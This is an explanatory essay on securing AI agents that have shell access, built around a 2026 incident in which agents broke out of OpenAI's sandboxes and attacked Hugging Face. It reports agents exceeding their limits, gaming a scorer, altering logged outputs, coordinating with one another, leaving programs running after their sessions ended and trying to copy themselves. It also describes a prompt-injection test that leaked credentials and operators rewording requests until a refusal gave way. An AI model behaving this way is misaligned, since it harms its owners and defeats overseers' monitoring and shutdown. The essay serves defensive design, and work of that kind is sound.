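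Thorough searching also makes an attack easier to detect. The NCSC says that current frameworks are easy to detect, though later ones may be less so. Its sample probably makes attacks look easier to detect than they are, because victims can report only the attacks they notice. Some attackers already take more care to avoid detection. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose agents reworked its tools whenever a security product detected them. Other attackers may not mind being noticed, since they lose little when an attempt is blocked and can move on to the next target.

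The November assessment may soon be out of date, because it covers attackers who mostly had cheap models. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed in December, after AISI's latest range tests.

### What an agent would need to work alone

Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, for a system that could run a whole campaign by itself. To qualify, an agent would have to attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group. It would have to at least match about ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on one operation.

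Besides being skilled at breaking in, a human group has to pay its bills, keep its computers running and avoid arrest. A HACCA would need to do some equivalent of each. In the cases above, people handled most of these tasks.

| What a HACCA would need | Where it came from in these cases |
|---|---|
| Skill at breaking in | The agents, mostly against known weaknesses |
| Computers to run the model on | AI companies, or attackers who ran open models |
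| Money and more computing power | The attackers, or customers whose keys they had stolen |
| A way to coordinate many copies of itself | Frameworks that attackers had built or downloaded |
| Protection from detection and shutdown | The attackers, who still lost their accounts when Anthropic found them |
| The ability to adapt and improve | The agents adapted to each target, while people refined the workflows |

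The computers are probably the most important of these for anyone trying to stop an attack. When Anthropic banned an account, the agents that depended on it lost their model. OpenAI could likewise halt its agents in July 2026 by stopping their runs. Neither method would work on an agent that had a copy of its model and could buy or steal computing power. Open-weight models are easy to copy, but the agent would still need suitable machines and would have to keep its owners from noticing.

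As for skill, one person's share of a three-month campaign is about 480 hours of work. If METR's time horizon of 27 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 480 hours in about 15 months, or early 2028. An agent that could succeed reliably against active defenders would probably take longer. Dividing the work among many agents might make such a campaign possible sooner.

An agent that damages its owner's systems needs much less than one used to break in. The owner already pays for the model, keeps it running and has given it a valid account. The agent can do its harm in one session, and it doesn't need to keep running after it is found.

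### Agents under orders

These cases are good evidence for the first three premises of the remote-operator comparison, because they show agents using an intruder's means with considerable skill and for longer than a person could. They are almost no evidence for the fourth premise, about how agents behave when nobody has told them to attack, because the operators were the ones who decided to attack. In the 2025 campaign, the operators also hid that intent from the agent.

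These cases are also not a sound basis for estimating how readily an agent goes along with an attack. An operator who meets a refusal can reword the request, start again or switch to another model. If a model refuses 90% of such requests and each new wording has an independent 10% chance of being accepted, an operator who tries 20 wordings has about an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Victims and investigators would see the attack that followed, but the refusals would leave no trace on the victim's network.

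## Where an agent differs from a remote intruder

When a developer gives an agent a shell to repair a program, nobody intends any damage. The agent has the same means as an intruder, but it differs in ways that change which defences work. The table compares an agent with an intruder who works by hand, although many intruders now use agents.

| | Remote intruder | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
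| Entry | Has to find a way in | Starts inside, with an account from its owner |
| Motive | Money, secrets or disruption | Usually the task; an outsider's aim after prompt injection |
| Memory | Remembers the network after losing access | Forgets when the session ends, unless it left notes |
| Number | One person or a small team | As many copies as the budget allows |
| Cost | Wages, tools and the risk of arrest, which the attacker bears | Tokens, which the owner usually pays for |
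| Record | Whatever the victim's logs caught | Commands, outputs and often written reasoning |
| Means of stopping | Closing the way in; arrest | Ending the run, cancelling credentials, withdrawing the model |

### Access and records

Login checks, firewalls and alerts about unfamiliar devices help a company keep outsiders out, but they do little against an agent, because its owner has given it an account. An intruder with a stolen password may attract attention by logging in from an unusual place at an unusual hour, whereas an agent works from the expected machine and is expected to be active at night.

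Companies are also giving agents more access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access was now routine.

However, a company can choose what an agent's account can do, whereas it can't choose which password an intruder steals. It can give each agent its own credential that opens only one repository and expires within an hour. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the package service, and removed it from new workloads only after the July outage. A log may not show which agent used a shared credential, and cancelling the credential interrupts every agent that relies on it. A narrow credential also stops limiting an agent once the agent finds a broader one.

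The owner can also keep a much better record than an intruder's victim can. The harness handles every command and its output, so it can save both, often with the model's written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could therefore study why the agents attacked Hugging Face, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions.

The harness records the command an agent uses to start a program, but if the program keeps running by itself, the harness may miss what it does later. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered recorded outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

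### Motive and memory

An agent usually exceeds its limits to finish its task, so its owner can remove much of the motive. The owner can check that the task is possible, state the limits and give the agent a way to report that it is stuck. These steps would not deter a thief. OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Removing any one of these might have prevented the attack.

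It can be harder to predict what a well-meaning agent will damage than what an intruder will. A company that expects thieves guards its customer records and bank accounts because they are worth stealing. An agent may interfere with anything that gets in the way of its task. Hurst's post on Unmitigated Risk describes an older OpenAI model that was supposed to win a chess match and did so by editing the file that stored the state of the game. A thief would have no use for that file, so few owners would think to protect it.

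An agent's motive can also change during a session. After a successful prompt injection, the agent may be working for an attacker, and clear instructions from its owner may no longer help.

An intruder who loses access to a network still remembers its layout and can return later with a better plan. An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last, so its owner can erase what it has learned by ending the session and restoring the machine, as long as the agent hasn't stored anything elsewhere.

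Agents do store things elsewhere, sometimes for ordinary reasons. OpenAI found agents in training that wrote notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Other agents sometimes found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to collaborate.

Personal assistants are designed to keep a memory, usually in text files. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an assistant condenses its memory, it may preserve its own errors or text an attacker has planted, and these can influence later sessions. A full reset therefore has to cover every place the agent can write to, including systems other teams run.

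### Copies with the same weaknesses

A company that runs 100 agents often runs 100 copies of one model, so whatever misleads one copy may mislead the rest. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. The company should then expect one case a day on average, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more agents misbehave on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the agents always fail together, all 100 misbehave on the same day, on average one day in 100, and none misbehave on the other days.

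Real agents fall between these extremes. Most of the agents active on the July message board joined the attack, but some refused. The agents also shared the mistaken belief about the scorer, and so held back answers that would have passed. Among several hundred people, someone would probably have submitted one to see what happened. Since the agents could read one another's messages, they may have picked up the mistake from the board as much as from their common training.

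Shared weaknesses also make it riskier to have one agent check another. If both run on the same model, the reviewer may accept the argument that misled the first agent. But defenders also benefit from the agents being copies, because a single correction reaches all of them. An owner can add a sentence to the system prompt of a thousand agents in a minute, which is much easier than changing the habits of a thousand employees.

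### Penalties, training and rehearsals

The threat of prison deters some human intruders, but a court cannot imprison an agent. It can punish the people responsible for the agent if it can identify them. CISA (2026), announcing guidance from six government agencies on adopting AI agents, lists "accountability gaps" among the new risks.

Agents can respond to a penalty that affects their task. In July, they held back answers because they feared disqualification. But this fear did not make them return to honest work, and many looked for ways to make the answers appear legitimate. Some believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing an answer they should not have had. One such agent received a message urging it to join a risky experiment because it had no score left to lose.

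Developers can change a model's behaviour more directly by training it. In Siren, Anthropic's newest models misused what they found outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. But training can also make behaviour worse without anyone noticing. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for intervening during training, but a company that only pays to use a model has to rely on the developer to do this.

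Owners can also test an agent before they depend on it. A company worried about intruders can hire penetration testers, but they are not the people who will attack it. A company that plans to use an agent can test the same model in the same harness and sandbox as often as it can afford. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memo from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, recommends adversarial testing in the specific circumstances and environment where a government agency will use a model. These details matter, as OpenAI found when it changed the harness and the system prompt.

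Testing can't easily rule out rare failures. By the earlier rule of thumb, an owner would need about 300,000 test sessions with no misbehavior to be reasonably confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one session in 100,000. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that models may behave differently in deployment than in adversarial tests.

Test results go out of date too. OpenAI points out that security gaps often appear when seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, combine. It is therefore building tools that use its own models to test its research systems regularly.

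### The off switch

A human intruder who has lost access can try again from another computer, but an agent can't choose its next command unless its model is running somewhere. The company using the agent can stop the harness, and if the model runs on a provider's computers, the provider can refuse to answer the agent's queries. This was possible even in July, when many of the agents' commands came from a hijacked application outside OpenAI's network, because the model choosing them ran on computers that OpenAI controlled.

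The switch helps only once someone knows to use it, and OpenAI let the runs continue after an early alert. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour's delay would still give agents time to do harm, but far less than the nearly seven hours they took in July to get from their first command on a Hugging Face worker to administrator rights. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

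Whoever shuts down an agent also has to find every copy of it. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. OpenAI later found another version, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. It had missed this version even though it was searching its own systems.

Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has done. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Some agents had set up programs to send information to the message board after their runs ended. After stopping a model, the owner still has to find such programs and cancel any stolen credentials.

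The deployer or provider could not shut down an agent that could keep a copy of its model running on computers outside their control. Defenders would have to trace those computers and persuade or compel their owners to act, much as they do with a criminal group's servers.

Pistillo and colleagues report that researchers have seen models try to copy themselves in experiments. That doesn't show that an agent could survive this way outside an experiment. But an owner who relies on the off switch should still protect the model's files and limit the agent's access to money and computing power.

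### Four rival comparisons

In a 2025 commentary for RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer say they think an insider is a better comparison for an agent than an intruder. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works for AI if "person" is changed to "entity". They divide the defences into measures taken before trusting someone, such as vetting, measures taken afterwards, such as continuous monitoring, and foundations such as governance.

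Harm that requires no break-in is easier to predict if the agent is compared to an insider rather than an intruder. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list used a function that the booking site allowed, so an owner watching for an intruder would have seen nothing suspicious. Thinking of the assistant as an insider would have led the owner to ask what it could do with its legitimate access.

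Comparing agents with insiders draws attention to how agents and people might affect one another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a worked example about a scheming AI at a company called RobotCorp with British guidance on insider risk. Both treat sabotage as important. But the example leaves out the possibility that the AI might influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems, both of which the guidance brought to mind. The paper also notes that the scheming it describes may never arise if the AI has no motive for it.

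An agent's owner can keep a record of its reasoning and every command it runs, which an employer can't do with a human spy. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones because AI systems can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns. They may turn out to be right about very capable agents, but they don't account for the records that owners can keep.

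Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Their first recommendation, to test models in thousands of staged situations, suggests otherwise, since no agency could do that with an employee before hiring them. They argue more convincingly that most American insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover an AI model with the same access.

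The idea of a confused deputy dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true" story about a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to its own folder so that it could save usage statistics. Users could name a file where the compiler should put debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did this without breaking in, while the compiler was working as its programmers intended.

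Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. The remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging file, so it would use each authority only for the intended file.

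The confused deputy comparison predicts prompt injection better than the remote intruder comparison does, because an outsider with no access can get a trusted program to use its access on the outsider's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 NCSC post by David C, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so owners can only reduce the risk. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the owner would let the stranger do.

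Unlike the agents in July, the compiler did not look for another way to reach a file when the first attempt failed. "The Confused Deputy" explains how an outsider can misuse an agent's authority, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to seek more authority.

The third comparison, with an untrusted program in an operating system, is more useful for predicting failures in the software around the model. In all four personal assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. An attacker who took over one could therefore interfere with the other. Operating systems avoid this by preventing programs from interfering with the code that restricts them.

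Comparing an agent to a remote intruder is less useful for predicting what the agent will do. According to Pirch and colleagues, personal assistants gain abilities through "skills", most of which are written descriptions of how to do something. The model selects tools as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task and what else the model has read. They argue that the system should stay secure whatever the model does, just as an operating system should stay secure when a user is tricked.

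Hurst's comparison of a benign agent to a careless employee may be the best guide to everyday problems. It fits DeepMind's finding that misunderstanding and overeagerness were common causes of the events its monitor flagged. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, is that agents work with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what a user wants. An owner who expects carelessness will keep backups, make actions reversible and require confirmation before deletions. Someone who thinks only about intruders may neglect these measures, because intruders seldom delete files by mistake.

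Official definitions of an insider often include a careless employee, because they cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". An agent differs from such an employee mainly in how it responds to being denied access. The employee usually asks for permission, but agents have sometimes spent days looking for another way in and found previously unknown flaws. Only the comparison with a remote intruder leads an owner to expect this.

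### An assumption about design

Defenders of the remote-operator comparison can accept every difference described so far, because they use the comparison as a design assumption, not a description of the agent's character. An engineer can design a bridge to carry a row of loaded lorries without predicting that they will all cross at once. Prasakis likewise assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox and asks whether the sandbox would still protect the host. David C starts from the confused deputy problem and similarly advises owners to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

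This reply is strongest when the possible damage is large. Anthropic divides the risk of its deployments into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage grows as agents gain access and abilities. If the chance of failure fell to a tenth but the damage per failure grew twentyfold, the expected loss would double. An owner reassured by the agent's good behaviour could easily overlook this. Designing for a hostile agent helps the owner stay focused on the possible damage.

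But nobody literally treats an agent as an intruder. No company would knowingly give an intruder enough access to take down one of its services, yet Anthropic routinely gives Claude that much because the work is worth the risk. An owner can assume the agent is an intruder when deciding how strong the barriers around that access should be, but still has to decide how much access the work justifies.

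Treating the agent as an intruder is sensible in the first hour after something goes wrong, when the priority is to end the run and cancel its credentials, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. The owner then needs to find out whether the agent misread an instruction, obeyed text written by a stranger or was given a task it could not complete. An owner who assumes the agent was hostile may strengthen the sandbox but give the next agent the same impossible task.

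## Writing a threat model for an agent with a shell

An owner who treats an agent as a possible intruder still has to decide which files, networks and credentials it may use. The threat model records those decisions and the reasons for them. SideKernel and Anthropic's products are based on threat models that their makers have published, and these threat models divide the problem differently.

### SideKernel: one adversary and two boundaries

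SideKernel runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, so the agent's programs never deal directly with the kernel of the developer's Mac. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary whatever causes it to do harm, so the developer doesn't have to predict whether a planted instruction or a mistake is more likely.

The south boundary, between the agent and the developer's computer, does not protect files that the developer has shared with the agent, so an agent can wreck the project folder without crossing it. At the north boundary, between the agent and the network, threats can go in both directions, because hostile material may also come in.

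A developer who worries mainly about a wiped disk might build the south boundary and forget the north one. Prasakis cites the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which was on the north side of OpenAI's sandboxes, to show how hard it is to contain a capable agent at the north boundary. He also says SideKernel's own controls do not address the two boundaries equally.

Prasakis designed SideKernel around the complaints of the people he surveyed, because a sandbox can't protect people who find it too awkward to run. He compared it with similar products on 23 tests of built-in features, such as whether file sharing works in both directions. SideKernel and Docker's sandbox scored highest. However, Prasakis wrote the tests as well as SideKernel, and the tests measure convenience, not how long each sandbox would contain a determined agent.

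### Anthropic's three risks and three places of defence

Anthropic divides the risks by where the harm starts. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Or an outsider may attack the model with prompt injection, or the software around it by conventional means.

Anthropic then places defences in the environment, the model and the content that the agent reads. Defences in the environment, such as sandboxes and egress controls, limit what the agent can do. Defences in the model, such as training, system prompts and automatic review, affect only what it tends to do. Defences for content include scanning what tools return and restricting the tools, for example by letting the agent read a database but not change it.

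Some of these defences do little against some of the risks. Screening content can't stop a mistake the model makes unprompted, because there is no hostile text to find. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the request came from the user, it got past the model's defences, which look for actions the user did not ask for. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have worked, and adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

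Anthropic therefore starts with the environment, as Prasakis does, and uses the other two places to make harmful attempts rarer. Those two matter more when the agent needs the access it might misuse. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, separates whether an agent can reach something from what it may do once there. A sandbox limits only what the agent can reach, so it would not have stopped the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

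### Asking a person or another model

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, users were tiring of the prompts. Anthropic's records showed that users approved about 93% of them, rising to 97% by August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic has better evidence of inattention from a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company that ran the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

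Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Asking a person as well would have added little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own company's systems may do better.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts instead. Anthropic reports that adding one to Claude Code cut them by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts in a morning would see eight, and would take about six mornings to reach the number at which the testers had almost stopped paying attention.

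The earlier figure of 83% for overeager actions caught by automatic review is much less certain than the 89%. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the 83% comes from only 52 real actions, of which the reviewing model missed nine (17%). With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

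That weakness may explain a much worse result in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account of a stress test. Auto mode stopped only 27 of 142 dangerous actions, or 19%. The test gave the agent jobs such as cleaning up code branches, sometimes with vague instructions about what to delete. Fixed rules also allowed some actions before the reviewing model saw them, and another Claude model did much of the labelling. The 19% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, but it suggests that automatic review does much better with plainly dangerous commands than with commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

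Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, but a person can read a few important changes more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

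Anthropic matches the strength of isolation to how well the user can judge commands. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command, but many people who use Claude Cowork for office work cannot. Anthropic therefore put Cowork's code execution inside a full virtual machine, where the barrier doesn't depend on the user's judgment.

Many companies run security software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic had not anticipated that the virtual machine's isolation would prevent this software from seeing inside it. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

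### A worked example

Suppose six developers run an online booking service for dental clinics and keep its code in one repository. A coding agent works overnight in a virtual machine on a company server. It can push changes to the repository and install packages. Because the packages come from many places, it can also connect to any website. It has a cloud token, a credential that lets it read the live service's error logs. A developer created the token in a hurry from her own account, so the token also lets the agent read and delete patients' records and their backups.

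The first step is to list who could make the agent do harm. For an assistant that repairs reported bugs, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) considered outsiders who could only read the code and file a bug report, and owners who could also change the code. An outsider's access was enough to compromise the assistant, because a report could contain instructions that a human reader would not see. The developers had relied on the person who selected a report for repair, who they said was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

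For the booking service, the list should therefore include anyone who can file a bug report, a careless developer, and the agent itself. Because the team treats the agent as hostile whatever the cause, it doesn't need a separate table of the agent's access for each of these.

| Access | Assets within reach | Worst action | Present barrier | Sign of trouble | Who stops it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
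| Repository | Source code; the live service, through automatic releases | Pushing a harmful change that goes live | Automated tests only | Changes to release settings or to files unrelated to the task | A developer, the next morning |
| Package installation over an open connection | Source code; credentials; other people's computers | Sending out the code or the token; attacking an outside system | None | A large upload or an unfamiliar address | The engineer on call, within an hour |
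| Cloud token | Patients' records and backups; the live service | Copying the records, then deleting them and the backups | None beyond the token's own limits | Requests for records when the task needs only logs | The engineer on call, within an hour |

OpenAI now aims to respond within an hour, which would be respectable for a company of six. But in the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, the attacker copied a whole database in 113 seconds. An engineer who took an hour to respond to a similar theft would arrive almost an hour after the copying had finished. When damage happens faster than the team can respond, an alert can only limit what happens next, so the team needs a barrier that works without anyone watching.

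The team must also check that someone would be alerted to signs of trouble. The company's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so alerts have to come from the repository host, the cloud provider and a program that checks outgoing traffic. CoSAI recommends alerts for refused connections, repeated policy violations and any attempt to change the sandbox's settings, with the logs kept where the agent can't write to them. If the agent used the token to delete the records, the cloud provider's log would show the developer deleting them, because the token came from her account.

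The steps in the last column are worth rehearsing. To stop this agent, the engineer on call has to end its run, cancel the token and suspend its access to the repository. If only the developer who created the token can cancel it and she is asleep, reaching her may take an hour.

### Removing the token and narrowing egress

The agent used the token only to read error logs, so the team can take the token away. Each evening, a program outside the sandbox copies the logs, removes patients' details and puts the result in the agent's folder. The team also limits outbound traffic to the model's provider, a company package service and the agent's assigned branch of the repository. Changes go live only after a developer has read them.

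| What the agent can do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or delete patients' records | Directly, within minutes | Only through a harmful change that a developer approves |
| Send out source code | To any address | Only through the permitted services |
| Attack outside systems | Directly | Only through a flaw in a permitted service, or through code that others later run |
| Reveal that something is wrong | By using one unfamiliar address among many | By making any connection that the sandbox refuses |
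| Do lasting damage before anyone can respond | Yes, on the same night | Much less, unless it gets out of the sandbox |

The new rules improve detection as well as prevention. An agent with an open connection may contact dozens of new addresses during a night of legitimate work, and an engineer would have to investigate each one to find the bad one. A refused connection is easy to notice when only three destinations are permitted, though some refusals will still be harmless, such as when the agent looks for a package in the usual public registry.

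Most of the remaining risk is that the developer reviewing the agent's changes will approve a harmful one. A bug report with hidden instructions might lead the agent to write a harmful change that looks like a sensible fix. The team can make review easier by preventing the agent from editing the release settings. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* similarly recommends that only a person edit the agent's own configuration files, and only by hand.

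If the copied logs prove too limited, the team could give the agent a much weaker token. NVIDIA advises owners to start with no credentials and add only what each task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens from a service that the agent can't read directly. A thief would get little use from a token that gives access to error logs and expires after an hour instead of 90 days.

The team should also confirm before every run that the sandbox enforces its rules, as CoSAI recommends, for example by attempting a connection that should fail. Such a check might have exposed the open connection that let Claude reach real companies during Anthropic's evaluations.

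Automatic review could add another check, but the team should look at its default limits. Auto mode ends an unattended run after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If the reviewing model had an independent 83% chance of catching each overeager action, it would have about a 2% chance of catching 20 without missing one. A team that wants to know about the first refusal should set up its own alert.

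### Whether better isolation would be enough

The worked example assumes that the sandbox holds. After the July 2026 intrusion, specialists disagreed about how far owners can rely on that.

Some people attributed the incidents to ordinary carelessness. The blog post *AI safety vs security* blames lax sandboxing at OpenAI, particularly an incomplete rule on outgoing requests and an allowlist entry that was far too broad. On this view, the models were capable, but their owners could have contained them with existing methods. Anthropic's incidents support this view more strongly than OpenAI's, because the agents there used a connection that people had left open.

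Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. In daily use, a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw behaves like one with no flaws. A buyer can check a sandbox's settings but has little way to judge what the maker missed.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July intrusion, calls it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments. She argues that owners can harden their sandboxes, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and agents with the same motives will try their hardest to find holes. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Prasakis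 chose a stripped-down virtual machine partly because it offers less to attack, but his tests don't measure how much this helps.

In September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to weigh both sides of the argument, and his account of the July case contains evidence for each. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws that no review of the settings would have revealed. But OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

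The two sides are partly answering different questions. Those who blame configuration are explaining why past escapes succeeded, while Cotra is predicting what will happen with stronger models. Her prediction also depends on the agents' motives staying the same, so she wants common standards to ensure that developers stop producing models motivated to cheat. If agents kept escaping from well-configured, fully patched sandboxes, the case for relying on configuration would be much weaker. If escapes nearly always involved a known mistake, her forecast would look too pessimistic, at least for the models of the time.

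AI capabilities are improving fast. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it will roughly triple in the six months Cotra mentions. Nobody knows how much a longer time horizon on software tasks helps an agent escape a sandbox. Still, a team that leaves its sandbox unchanged for two years is betting on slower progress.

Docker's *17,600 Actions* sets alignment aside and asks what authority to give a program that can run code, hold credentials and go on testing paths long after a person would have stopped. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in presenting this as an engineering problem. Still, the question is the right one for the booking service, because its developers can't retrain the model but can decide what an agent would find if it got out of its virtual machine. Removing the token protects patients' records only if nothing else on the server holds a similar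 credential, so the server shouldn't be used for anything else.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), signed by 420 scientists in October, calls for both stronger containment and more research on alignment. It recommends that organisations start by airgapping models that are capable of hacking, which means disconnecting them from the internet. For models that do have a connection, it recommends basing the range of permitted actions on how well people can predict the model's behaviour. The letter also proposes an international body to set standards and record containment failures, which might eventually give buyers some of the information that Whiteley says they lack.

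Airgapping suits a laboratory that tests its own models. A team that rents a commercial model over the internet can't airgap its agent, because the agent would lose access to the model. The team could run an open-weight model on its own isolated machines, but it would have to buy hardware and accept a less capable agent. Bringing in packages and sending out finished work would also take longer. Most small companies will probably get no closer to an airgap than limiting the agent to three permitted destinations.

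### What government agencies advise

The agencies that published advice in 2026 agree on most of the controls. They differ mainly in how much they would let an agent do.

| Source | Where it starts | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies from five countries, May 2026 | The task | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work; never give them broad access |
| Britain's NCSC, earlier guidance | The owner's ability to supervise | Do not deploy an agent you cannot understand, monitor or contain |
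| Britain's NCSC, interim advice, August 2026 | The autonomy the agent needs | Strengthen the sandbox, network limits and oversight as the risk grows |
| NIST, the US standards institute | Identity and permission | Check each request, whatever network it comes from |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, is the strictest. It even suggests that an organisation consider abolishing a tedious process before giving it to an agent. Under its rule, the booking team should never have issued the original token. Whether the rule allows the narrower token is arguable, since the agent no longer sees patients' records but still writes the software that handles them.

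Many companies, including Anthropic, have already gone further than this rule allows. A widely ignored rule may protect them less than guidance on taking the same risks more safely.

The NCSC's August advice comes closer to that. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that it is mainly for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the advice's three levels of human involvement: the agent suggests and a person acts, the agent acts but a person approves each step, or the agent acts alone. The controls should become stronger as the agent gains freedom. The NCSC also co-wrote the stricter May guidance, so the change of emphasis may reflect a different audience more than a change of mind.

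For risky deployments, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox that refuses network connections by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, which comes close to comparing an agent with a remote operator. It also wants named people to be responsible for each agent and able to halt it at once, if necessary by cutting off its network access and its connection to the model. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

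The NCSC's earlier guidance set a simpler test. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it as saying that an agent whose actions you can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". Applied strictly, the test would rule out many agents already in use. It would have ruled out the booking team's first design on containment alone.

NIST has produced less guidance specific to agents. The six agencies refer readers to its 2020 guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a program gets no privileges for being inside a network and the system checks every request. The guidance was written before agents with shells were common, but the approach suits them because they start inside the network. NIST also has a project on identity and authorisation for AI agents.

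The NCSC and the six agencies want every agent to have its own identity, which would have kept the developer's name out of the cloud provider's log. But Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have a separate identity or act as an extension of its user, and thinks the answer may be a blend of the two.

### What the assumption costs

Designing for a hostile agent takes time as well as money. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any that needs the network or the host weakens the isolation. Strong isolation can also make a product less reliable. When Cowork's entire agent ran inside its virtual machine, any startup fault in the machine made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and kept only code execution inside.

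According to NVIDIA, a virtual machine's computing overhead is often modest compared with that of querying the model. Developers' patience is usually a tighter limit than computing power. Suppose a strict sandbox prevents 99% of the damage but developers use it in only 40% of sessions, while a looser one prevents 80% and they use it in 90%. Overall, the strict sandbox prevents about 40% of the damage and the looser one 72%. An owner who can make the strict sandbox compulsory avoids this problem, but only if people don't find ways to work without it.

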